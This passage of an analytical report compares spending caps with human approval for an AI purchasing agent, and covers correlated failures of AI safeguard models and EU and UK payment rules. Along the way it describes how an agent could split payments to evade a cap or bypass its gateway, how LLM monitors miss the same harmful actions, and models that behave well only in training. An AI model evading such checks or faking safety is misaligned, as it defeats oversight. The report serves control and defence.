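If nobody has tested the managers, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0 to $20,200. It would be about $17,500 at the lowest catch rate in the experiments described earlier (13.6%) and about $4,900 at the highest (75.8%).

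Suppose a company faces two bad purchase orders, one for $20,000 and one for $200. A cap of $500 per purchase blocks the first and lets the second through, so the company loses $200. If managers approved orders instead, they would have to stop 99% of bad orders to do as well on average. To show that they can, they would have to catch all of about 300 fake orders in a test.

The cap does so well because nearly all the money is in one order. If the same $20,200 came from 101 bad orders of $200 each, the cap would stop none of them, but managers who caught 80% of them would cut the expected loss to $4,040.

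Small errors are common when sellers are dishonest. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. These rates come from deliberate traps, so they don't show how often an agent would make such errors with ordinary suppliers.

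In one task with a budget of $0.024, two models had each spent $0.012 when a seller asked for a repeat payment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001, bringing its total to $0.013, and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the data it needed elsewhere for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022, and passed. A budget of $0.020 would have blocked the correct purchase and allowed the mistaken one. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment, which would catch both kinds of error, whatever their size.

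### When the agent splits its payments

The $500 cap also depends on a refused order staying refused. An agent could still buy the $20,000 item in 40 instalments of $500, and the company would then lose the full $20,200. To prevent this, the company needs a cap on total spending.

A monthly cap has to exceed ordinary spending, or the agent will run out of money before the month ends. If ordinary spending is $20,000, the company might set the cap at $25,000. If the agent wastes all of it, the company loses $25,000, which is more than the two original errors cost with no control. The cap is still useful, because without it an agent that went badly wrong could spend everything in the account.

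The monthly cap is also weak against the original $20,000 order. If ordinary spending is $1,000 on each of 20 working days, the order fits under the cap only during the first five. If the order is equally likely to come on any day, the expected loss is 25% of $20,000 plus the $200 error, or $5,200. If the order goes through, only $5,000 is left for everything else, so the system refuses about 150 legitimate purchases.

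A daily cap can limit total spending much more tightly, since it only has to cover one day's ordinary spending. With a limit of $1,200 a day, the agent can't place the $20,000 order. If it wastes every dollar and somebody shuts it down after two days, the company loses at most $2,400. The loss could reach $24,000 if ten such agents failed together for two days, or if one agent failed for 20 working days before anybody noticed.

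| Control | Expected loss from the two errors | Most the company can lose if one agent goes badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,200 | Everything in the account |
| Approval, tested at 80% | $4,040 | No fixed limit |
| Approval, untested | $0 to $20,200 | No fixed limit |
| $500 per purchase | $200 | No fixed limit, because the agent can split payments |
| $25,000 a month | $5,200 | $25,000 in a month |
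| $1,200 a day, shutdown after two days | $200 | $2,400 |

(The middle column assumes that the agent doesn't split the $20,000 order.)

An approval step puts no fixed limit on the loss because it only removes a share of it. If the agent sent 200 bad orders of $500 each, managers who caught 80% of them would still let $20,000 through.

### The formulas and what they assume

For bad orders that would cost *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, with chances *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on that managers stop them,

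expected loss with approval = (1 − *c*₁)*L*₁ + (1 − *c*₂)*L*₂ + …

If managers are equally likely to catch every bad order, this simplifies to (1 − *c*) times the total. But they may stop 80% of small bad orders and only half of large ones, in which case the expected loss in the example is $10,040. The company would therefore learn very little about 99% of the money at risk from a test made up of small fake orders.

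With a cap of *K* per purchase,

remaining loss = the sum of all bad orders that cost *K* or less

This assumes that the agent doesn't split or resubmit what the system refuses. For a cap on total spending, the maximum loss is *C* × *T* × *N*, as derived earlier, where *C* is the cap per period, *T* is the number of periods before shutdown, and *N* is the number of agents with separate caps. Part of a day counts as a full day, so if the agent goes wrong on Monday afternoon and somebody stops it on Wednesday morning, the maximum loss is $3,600.

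These formulas count only the money paid and assume that the system enforces the cap. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on proving spending limits for AI agents, reports a defect in its own enforcement that was found only after the proofs were finished. Everything an operator could inspect was correct, but asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement would have exposed the defect. The purchasing company can run this check by switching off the cap in a test copy of the payment system. If all its routine checks still pass, they don't test the cap.

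### The cost of reviewing and refusing good orders

A control that refused every order would have an expected loss of zero, so the comparison also has to include what each control costs the business:

total cost = expected loss + cost of review + (good orders refused × cost of each refusal)

Suppose a review takes three minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, or $3 an order. Reviewing 200 orders a month then costs $600. If managers also refuse 5% of the 198 good orders, and each refusal costs $30 in delay and extra work, that adds about $300. The approval step then costs about $4,940 a month in all.

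The $500 cap needs no reviewer, but it also blocks legitimate orders above that amount. Suppose the company needs one $900 pump each month. If an employee can buy the pump by hand for $50 of extra work, the cap's total cost is $250. If the blocked order stops a production line for a day at a cost of $5,000, the total rises to $5,200, and the approval step becomes the cheaper control. The company should review last year's orders above $500 before it sets the limit.

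Payment companies face the same trade-off between missing fraud and declining good payments. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that a fraud model tuned only to reduce missed fraud can learn to decline some groups of customers disproportionately. Managers told only to stop bad orders might similarly refuse every small or unfamiliar supplier.

A formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) helps to decide how many actions a person should review. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

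*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *c*ᵣ is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how far errors build on earlier errors that nobody reviewed. The formula is a conceptual model, and nobody has fitted it to data. If errors don't build on each other, *β* is zero and the answer is all or nothing: review everything if *h* is greater than *c*ᵣ, and otherwise nothing. With *β* at 1.5 and harm at about a third of the review cost, the cheapest course is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed.

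Without a cap, the purchasing agent's expected harm is $20,200 ÷ 200, or $101 an order, well above the $3 cost of a review. With the $500 cap, it falls to $1, and reviewing every order no longer pays. The formula assumes that review prevents all harm, so if managers miss some bad orders, the company should multiply the expected harm by the catch rate. Leaving aside wrongly refused orders, review without a cap is worth its cost even if managers stop only 3% of bad orders, since 3% of $101 is $3.03. A weak approval step can therefore be worth keeping when there is no cap.

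### Which harms each control covers

The comparison so far covers only money that the agent pays out. The company may also rely on its managers to prevent other harms.

| Harm | Spending cap | Approval of each order |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Limits the total, if the system enforces it | Stops a share that depends on the catch rate |
| Wrong supplier | Limits the money lost but doesn't identify the supplier | Can stop the order, if the manager sees and checks the supplier's name |
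| Binding contract | No protection if the agent can agree without paying | Can stop it, if contracts also wait for a manager |
| Data disclosure | No protection | No protection, unless outgoing messages also wait for a manager |

The approval step in the company's design covers only orders, so neither control prevents the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another. Replacing approval with a cap wouldn't change that, but it would remove the only check on whether the supplier is the right one.

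### Can strong protection against one harm make up for a gap elsewhere?

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the agent discloses confidential prices, and the company estimates that a disclosure would cost $30,000. The expected loss from disclosures is $600 a month. Lowering the spending cap from $500 to $100 might prevent the $200 bad order, but it would not change the expected loss from disclosures. If managers reviewed outgoing messages as well as orders, and stopped 80% of disclosures, that loss would fall to $120 a month.

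| | Overspending | Data disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 cap | $200 | $600 | $800 |
| Approval of orders and messages | $4,040 | $120 | $4,160 |

The cap has a lower total than the approval step, even though its expected loss from disclosure is five times as high. The lower total makes the cap the better control only if the company may add the two columns together.

There is a good case for pricing harms and adding them up. A company has limited money for safety, and if it insists on closing every gap, it may spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a large one. Pricing each harm also keeps people from overlooking one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the RAND Corporation recommended a military strategy in 1950 without counting the deaths of aircrew, which had the same effect as valuing their lives at zero. A company makes the same mistake if it leaves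 disclosure out of its calculations because it is hard to price. Defenders of such prices also argue that using them helps officials save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget.

But the total depends on the estimated cost of a leak. In the example, the cap remains the better option until the expected loss from disclosure reaches $4,800 a month, which happens if a leak costs $240,000 instead of $30,000. Few companies could say confidently which figure is more accurate.

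The two harms may also fall on different people. Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, distinguishes two ways of judging a risk. Conventional risk analysis accepts an option if its total benefits outweigh its total risks. The ethical review of clinical trials is stricter and requires that the benefits to each person outweigh the risk to that person. The cap saves the purchasing company money, but a disclosure hurts the supplier whose prices leak, and that supplier gains nothing from the savings.

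Some harms are so severe that people want to avoid them even if that means a higher average loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half the expected deaths, but a cautious person might reasonably prefer the first. French transport regulators take the cautious view. Under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), guidance from the national safety authority for urban rail, a new tram or metro must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. But its designers may not make up for weak protection against collective accidents, such as derailments, with better protection against individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. They may, however, make up for a weakness in one piece of equipment with other equipment or an operating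 rule.

Even harms that contribute to the same final damage may not be interchangeable in law. The US Environmental Protection Agency let factories offset an increase in one ozone-forming pollutant by cutting another, at a conversion ratio meant to leave the air at least as clean. In the agency's example, a factory could offset 200 extra tons of nitrogen oxides a year by cutting 1,150 tons of volatile organic compounds. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the D.C. Circuit struck down the programme because the wording of the Clean Air Act requires cuts in the same pollutant. The court did not rule on whether the exchange would have protected the air, so the agency's scientific argument is still a fair model of what an exchange needs, which is a shared final harm and a defensible conversion ratio. Overspending and disclosure have neither, unless the company bears the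 whole cost of both and money fully repairs the damage.

A company can build this restriction into its calculations. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015) describes two ways to add up the results of a group of banks. One adds all profits and losses, so that a profitable bank offsets a failing one. The other counts only the losses. Suppose the purchasing company will tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 a month from overspending and $200 from disclosure. With the cap, its expected loss is $800 below the overspending limit and $400 above the disclosure limit. The cap therefore passes by $400 under the first method but fails by $400 under the second.

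The EU's AI Act uses both kinds of test for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk. The purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, but the rule suits it well. Duplicates and inflated prices can share one limit because both losses are in dollars and fall on the same company. Disclosure and binding contracts each need their own limit, and a tight spending cap doesn't help the company meet either one.

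*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to single actions. Its method deducts from a budget for each risky action but adds nothing back for an action that reduces risk, so an agent can't qualify to take a dangerous step by first taking several safe ones.

### A design that uses both controls

The harm table suggests using each control where it works best. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) bases the need for human approval on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be undone. It uses separate limits, including budget caps, to contain the damage when individually safe actions do harm together. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, likewise recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions,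 and regular audits of whether that approval still works.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) gives more detailed rules. Payments up to a fixed amount go ahead. For a larger payment, software calculates a reserve, a cautious estimate of the possible loss, and releases the payment only if the reserve fits within what is left of a risk budget. Otherwise the payment becomes a draft that waits for a person's approval. The fixed amount doesn't rise when the agent has more budget left, and a payment split into parts counts as one. Actions that bind an outside party form a separate class whatever their size, because Chen thinks reversing such an obligation is impossible to price "at any budget". If the reserve for one of these actions doesn't fit, the software passes it to a person.

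The purchasing company would have to adapt these rules. It has no tested way to calculate reserves, so it would do better to require a person's approval for every larger order. Every purchase order also binds a supplier, so without reserves a person would have to handle all 200 orders. The company could exempt small orders that it has a right to cancel. It would also need its daily cap, because small payments don't count against the risk budget in Chen's scheme, and a stream of unrelated $100 errors could continue unchecked.

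| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Order up to $500 from an approved supplier, with a right to cancel | The agent acts alone, up to $1,200 a day |
| Order from $500 to $5,000 | Blocked until managers pass a test, then waits for a manager, up to $10,000 a month |
| Order above $5,000 | The agent may not place it |
| New supplier | A person checks the supplier and adds it to the list |
| Contract or lease | The agent may not agree to one |
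| Message to a supplier | The agent may send only a standard order form |

Without the $5,000 ceiling, managers could approve orders of any size, and the $20,000 error would go to them. With an 80% catch rate, the expected loss would be $200 + 20% of $20,000, or $4,200, which is slightly worse than having them review everything. With the ceiling, the system refuses the $20,000 order and the loss is $200 again. If the agent went badly wrong and somebody stopped it after two days, both in the same month, the company would pay out at most $12,400, even if the managers approved everything they saw.

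Managers would also have far less to read. If five orders a month fall between $500 and $5,000, a manager can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in under two hours, compared with ten hours to spend three minutes on each of the 200. But having so few orders makes the managers harder to test. Fifty-nine fake orders would stand out among five real ones, and adding only two a month would make the test last two and a half years. The company should run most of the test before launch, using altered copies of past orders, and limit the agent to orders of $500 or less until the managers have passed the test.

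## When do the substitute and the original control fail together?

In the design that combines caps, a supplier list and managers' approval, a bad order has to get past several controls. The design is much weaker if one fault can disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two controls are independent when the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail.

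Independence matters if the company keeps its untested approval step and adds a cap behind it. The cap is meant to catch bad orders that managers miss, so it adds little if whatever misled the managers also gets the order past the cap. Independence matters just as much if the company replaces approval with several substitutes, because multiplying their failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if they fail independently.

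A substitute can have the same weakness as the control it replaces. If managers miss fake suppliers because someone has added false entries to the supplier database, an automatic check against the same database will miss them too.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose the company relies on two controls to stop oversized orders, and each fails on 10% of them. If the failures are independent, both controls fail on 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of oversized orders.

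Reliability engineers correct this figure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share *β* of each control's failures has a common cause that disables both controls, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each control fails with probability *p*, then

chance that both fail = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 10% and *β* at 20%, the result is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. That is more than two and a half times the 1% for independent controls, although four in five failures have separate causes.

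| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Two controls all fail | Three controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A third control makes a large difference only when the common cause is rare. With *β* at 20%, it lowers the risk from 2.6% to 2.1%, and adding more controls cannot bring it below 2%. The company would do better to keep two controls and remove half of their common causes, which would lower the risk to 1.8%.

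Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the figure would be 10%, the same as for one technique. By the beta-factor formula, a common cause behind just 1% of failures raises the risk from one in ten billion to one in a thousand.

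*β* is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers have worked on common-cause failures for decades, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. But the purchasing company has no failure records for its new controls, so any value it chose would be a guess. It can still look for parts that its controls share.

### Independent protection layers

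Chemical plants have a strict way of doing this, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE's *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, analysts take one cause and one consequence at a time and ask whether the safeguards between them reduce the risk enough. A safeguard earns credit only if it is an independent protection layer. Engineers Ireland lists four tests:

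1. It is specific to the hazard in question.
2. It is independent, so the performance of other safeguards does not affect it.
3. It is dependable, which means that it reduces the risk by as much as the analysis assumes.
4. It is auditable, so that people can inspect and maintain it.

AIChE also requires a protection layer to be independent of the initiating event, the fault that starts the accident. In an example from GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a controller monitors the liquid in a high-pressure vessel and closes a valve if the level falls too low. If the controller fails, pressure can escape and rupture equipment downstream. A low-level alarm counts as an independent layer because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, so the controller's failure does not disable it. The alarm is also available at least 90% of the time.

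Now suppose the plant has both an alarm and an automatic shut-off, and both read the level from one sensor. If the sensor sticks at "normal", neither one activates. Giving full credit to both layers would count the same working sensor twice. If each layer fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from the sensor, both fail about 5.3% of the time instead of 1%. The second layer roughly halves the risk instead of dividing it by ten, as full credit assumes.

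Controls can share something less obvious than a sensor. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers that have separate components but use the same electricity, compressed air or cooling water, or stand where one fire could destroy both.

The purchasing company can put its own controls through the four tests.

| Test | $500 cap per purchase | Managers' approval |
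|---|---|---|
| Specific | Passes for oversized orders, fails for invented suppliers | Passes for any fault that the approval screen reveals |
| Independent | Passes if the agent does not supply the amount that the system checks | Passes if managers see evidence that the agent did not write |
| Dependable | An engineer can find out in an afternoon | Unknown until someone tests the managers |
| Auditable | Passes if the system logs refusals and staff repeat the test | Passes if the company keeps sending fake orders |

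The consultancy Primatech points out that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard but not another. The company therefore has to repeat the exercise for each kind of bad order. It can't give the untested approval step credit for any of them, because nobody knows how reliable that step is.

According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, analysts normally determine during the analysis whether a protection layer is effective and independent, but often nobody considers how to audit it until someone has to.

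### What the controls on an agent share

The purchasing company's equivalent of a shared sensor is the field that holds an order's price. Suppose the agent orders 40 bearings at $230 each and enters $230 where the total should be. The payment system compares $230 with the $500 cap and lets the order through. It also uses $230 to determine whether a manager needs to see the order, so no manager does. One wrong number makes both controls fail, and the company owes $9,200. The system could avoid this by calculating the total from the supplier's quotation.

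Both controls may also depend on the same credentials. If the agent and the approval software log in to the payment system through the same account, the system can't distinguish an approval from a request, and anyone who steals that login can get past both controls. Narasimha recommends a separate identity for every agent. The same design puts some rules in the system that carries out the action, so they still apply if the agent bypasses the gateway that normally checks its requests. The purchasing company could similarly ask its bank to limit the agent's account. The bank's software and staff are separate from the company's, but the bank might refuse a payment only after the order has become binding.

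Caps and approvals often depend on one policy server, a program that stores the rules and decides which requests to allow, refuse or hold. If the server stops and the payment system lets orders through by default, both controls stop working. Refusing orders by default prevents this but delays some purchases, and it doesn't help if the server is running with a wrong rule. For example, an employee who marks a supplier as exempt from all checks switches off both controls for that supplier. Even Narasimha's design, which has seven technical layers, depends on its policy engines, gateway and identity provider being trustworthy.

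A manager who sees only the agent's summary isn't independent of the initiating event. If the agent misreads a quotation, its summary will repeat the mistake, and the manager will approve an order on terms the supplier never quoted. The approval screen should therefore show the quotation itself and the last price the company paid, taken from its accounts. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had a similar weakness because the same software ran the treatment and guarded against overdoses.

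A cap that the agent can alter is not an independent control. Kaptein and colleagues make the same objection to safeguards that run inside the agent's program, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent.

People can also be a common cause of failure. If the head of purchasing both sets the cap and approves the orders, pressure to keep production going may lead them to raise the cap and approve orders more quickly in the same week.

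### How often AI safeguards miss the same things

A company might use a second language model to check the agent's orders. The two models can run on separate computers under separate accounts and still make the same mistakes.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safeguards miss the same agent actions. The test used 1,119 actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. The table gives results for the rules and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

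| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model behaved almost exactly as independent controls would. The two Claude models missed nearly five times as many actions together as independence predicts, which corresponds to a *β* of a little under 50%. Yang also calculates how many independent layers would protect equally well. For two equally good layers, this number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the single miss rate. The two Claude models together protected as well as ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, independent layers.

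Using a second model from another company barely helped. An OpenAI model paired with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.38 layers.

Improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the share of harmful actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. The purchasing company should therefore judge a new control by the bad orders it stops that the existing controls miss.

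The result also depends on whether referring a harmful action to a person counts as catching it, as it does in the first of Yang's figures above. One model missed only 1.4% of harmful actions on that basis, but 9.8% if referrals counted as misses. If the purchasing company's AI reviewer passes doubtful orders to managers whom nobody has tested, the lower figure is right only if those managers catch every harmful order they are sent.

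Yang's study found no correlation between rules and models, but the data were too limited to rule one out. On risky code collected by another team, the rules and models were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence. Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the safeguards, but an attacker who knew the rules could look for actions that both the rules and the models miss.

Separate safeguards can fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which AI-written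 programs showed the same pattern. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A manager and an AI reviewer might likewise both miss a well-forged quotation, even if they share no equipment.

Language models also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same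 one.

The models were answering quiz questions, and the 60% measures how similar their errors are, not how often two models are wrong together. Still, the grading result is a good reason not to rely only on a model from the same family to check a purchasing agent's orders.

Dung and Mai ask more broadly whether the methods developers use to make AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They check seven methods against seven conditions that could cause failure. Three of the methods take relatively few resources to add to current systems: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions could cause all three to fail. For example, a model might learn to behave well only during training, or judging an answer might prove as hard as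 producing it.

Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that only pretends to be safe, while representation engineering might miss it. They also think representation engineering could work in several cases where debate would fail. They conclude that researchers should often choose a less reliable method whose weaknesses differ from those of existing methods over a more reliable one that shares them.

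Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Counting shared weaknesses can't give a probability of joint failure, because some conditions may be far more likely than others, and a condition may not defeat every vulnerable method each time it occurs.

### How much credit a partly dependent control deserves

None of this makes a second control pointless. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes current techniques for managing AI risk as all flawed, but says that layering them can offer much stronger protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, explain why this can hold even when failures are correlated. Adding a second safeguard reduces the failure rate by

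*p*₁ × (1 − *q*)

where *p*₁ is the chance that the existing safeguard fails and *q* is the chance that the new one fails in the same cases. Correlation raises *q*, but the new safeguard still helps unless *q* reaches 100%. In the earlier example with *β* at 20%, *q* is about 26%, so the second control stops roughly 74% of what the first lets through. It would stop 90% if the two were independent.

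Standard layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would give that second control no credit. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes this as pessimistic and says that assuming full independence may be too optimistic. The correct joint failure rate for the same two controls is 2.6%, but giving the second no credit produces 10% and assuming full independence produces 1%.

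The pessimistic method is still better for deciding whether the purchasing agent can start. The company doesn't know how often its managers miss bad orders or how closely their failures correlate with the cap's, so it has no basis for any figure in between. It can keep the approval step running and count its contribution as zero until a test supports a higher figure.

A reliable cap makes the missing figures less important, because two controls can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. If the cap fails on 1% of oversized orders, at most 1% get past both controls, however careless the managers are. This limit doesn't apply to invented suppliers or disclosed prices, which the cap can't stop.

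The company can also measure *q*. Suppose it gives 100 fake bad orders to an AI reviewer, which misses 20, and then sends those 20 to the managers. If the managers stop ten, *q* is 50% and ten of the 100 orders get past both. If the managers catch 80% of bad orders in general, multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted only four. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same kind of gap in a set of seven safeguards for language models. Wherever their data were precise enough to compare, the full set let through more than they had calculated from testing each safeguard separately.

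## What happened where one type of control replaced another?

The purchasing company can also learn from organisations that have made such replacements. European banks let customers make many small payments without authentication and rely on limits instead. Developers of coding agents have replaced permission prompts with restricted environments and automatic checks. The maker of a radiation machine replaced its hardware safeguards with software, and Uber switched off a test car's emergency braking and relied on the person in the driving seat.

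### Small payments in Europe

Banks and other payment providers in the EU must normally use strong customer authentication for electronic payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the customer must supply at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the customer must also see the amount and the recipient, and the authentication code works only for that payment, so the customer approves the payment as well as proving their identity.

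The bank may skip it for small payments within these limits:

| Payment | Limit on one payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

The bank needs to apply only one of the two limits in the last column. Suppose a thief steals a contactless card just after its owner has entered the PIN. The €150 limit counts only earlier payments, so a thief who has already spent €150 can tap once more for €50, taking €200 in total. If the bank limits the number of payments instead, the thief can make five €50 payments, taking €250. Either limit caps the loss without checking whether the person holding the card is its owner.

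For larger remote payments, the bank has to show that its fraud rate is low. It may skip authentication up to an amount that depends on that rate:

| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bank calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type. It must count all stolen money, including any it later recovers. It must also check each payment in real time for warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or an unexpected location.

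Suppose customers make €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €50,000, or 0.05%, is fraudulent. At that rate, the bank may skip authentication for payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €70,000, the bank must report this to its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the bank must authenticate payments between €100 and €250 again until the rate has been back down for a full quarter. Auditors check the method and the fraud figures every year, and in the first year the auditor must come from outside the bank.

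The calculation combines payments with and without authentication, which can hide a higher fraud rate among the unauthenticated ones. In the example, €80 million of authenticated payments might have a fraud rate of 0.02% and the other €20 million a rate of 0.17%. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, even though fraud was more than eight times as common among payments where the bank skipped the check. The bank must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator can find the problem by asking for those figures.

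### What happened to fraud

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives results for 2024. Customers authenticated only 40% of electronic card payments, but these made up 64% of the total value. Card fraud was €1.3 billion, or about 33 cents for every €1,000 spent. Within the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it.

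Banks don't choose at random which payments to exempt, so that comparison doesn't show that skipping authentication doubled fraud. For credit transfers, however, the authenticated ones have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB explain that banks usually authenticate the riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. To measure the effect of authentication itself, a bank could require it for a random sample of payments that qualify for an exemption and compare the fraud rates.

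Much of the apparent danger of exempting remote card payments comes from the fact that they are remote. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate was about 0.11% for remote card payments that banks exempted because they were small, and about 0.08% for those they exempted after a risk analysis, both well above the 0.033% for all card payments. But the rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, compared with 0.007% for payments in person.

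The small payments had a higher fraud rate than the risk-analysed ones, which can be as large as €500. A low limit caps the loss from each fraud, but a thief can still succeed often.

Under these rules, European customers can keep a list of trusted recipients, similar to the purchasing company's list of approved suppliers, and pay anyone on it without authentication. The fraud rate for credit transfers under this exemption was low, but higher than the rate for all credit transfers. Such a list doesn't help when someone has tricked the customer into adding the wrong recipient.

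### Who pays when a payment is fraudulent

A bank that chooses to skip authentication saves its customers some trouble but takes on liability for unauthorised payments. Because it bears much of the cost if it misjudges the risk, it has a reason to set its own limits carefully.

Customers can be worse off when they do authenticate. They bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. In about three quarters of credit transfer fraud by value, the fraudster manipulated the customer into making the payment, so the customer saw the amount and approved it. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries treat every authenticated transfer as authorised by the customer, which leaves the customer with the loss. A purchasing company would be in a similar position if its managers approved an order from an invented supplier, because the company itself would have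 signed the order.

UK customers have more protection. Banks fully refund customers in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The UK also requires banks to refund many victims who were tricked into making a transfer, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of the losses those rules covered in their first year. A refund moves the loss from the customer to a bank without reducing it, and the criminals keep the money.

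These rules make the payment exemptions look safer to a customer than the same limits would to the purchasing company. If the company's agent orders the wrong part from a real supplier, the payment is genuine and the bank owes the company nothing.

### The UK removes its contactless limit

In 2026 the UK went the other way and replaced fixed limits on contactless card payments with banks' own judgement of risk. The limit on a single payment had risen from £10 in 2007 to £100 in 2021, according to Which?'s *Contactless £100 cap ending*. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, ended that limit and the cumulative limits on 19 March 2026 through its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). A bank may now skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low risk.

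The FCA had little evidence about how this would work. Its *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) records that 84% of the members of the public who responded opposed the change, many because they feared more fraud. The FCA thought this unlikely because it expected banks to keep their limits for the time being, and banks would still have to refund customers. For the same reason, it didn't quantify the costs and benefits. It set no maximum fraud rate, unlike for larger remote payments, but it told banks that a significant rise in fraud could mean they were using the exemption too freely.

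City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* reports that the largest banks kept the £100 cap when the rule changed. All 13 card providers that Which? contacted said they had no immediate plans to raise or remove it. UK losses from unauthorised fraud of all kinds then fell by 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The fall is not evidence about contactless payments without a cap, because hardly anyone was making them by card.

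Fraud losses under the cap are better documented. Contactless fraud cost 1.2p for every £100 spent in the first half of 2025, compared with 6.9p for card fraud overall. Contactless losses still rose by 8% in 2025, to £46.8 million (UK Finance, 2026).

### Coding agents

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands. This approval step was weak, because professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment described earlier. Anthropic introduced two substitutes that work in different ways.

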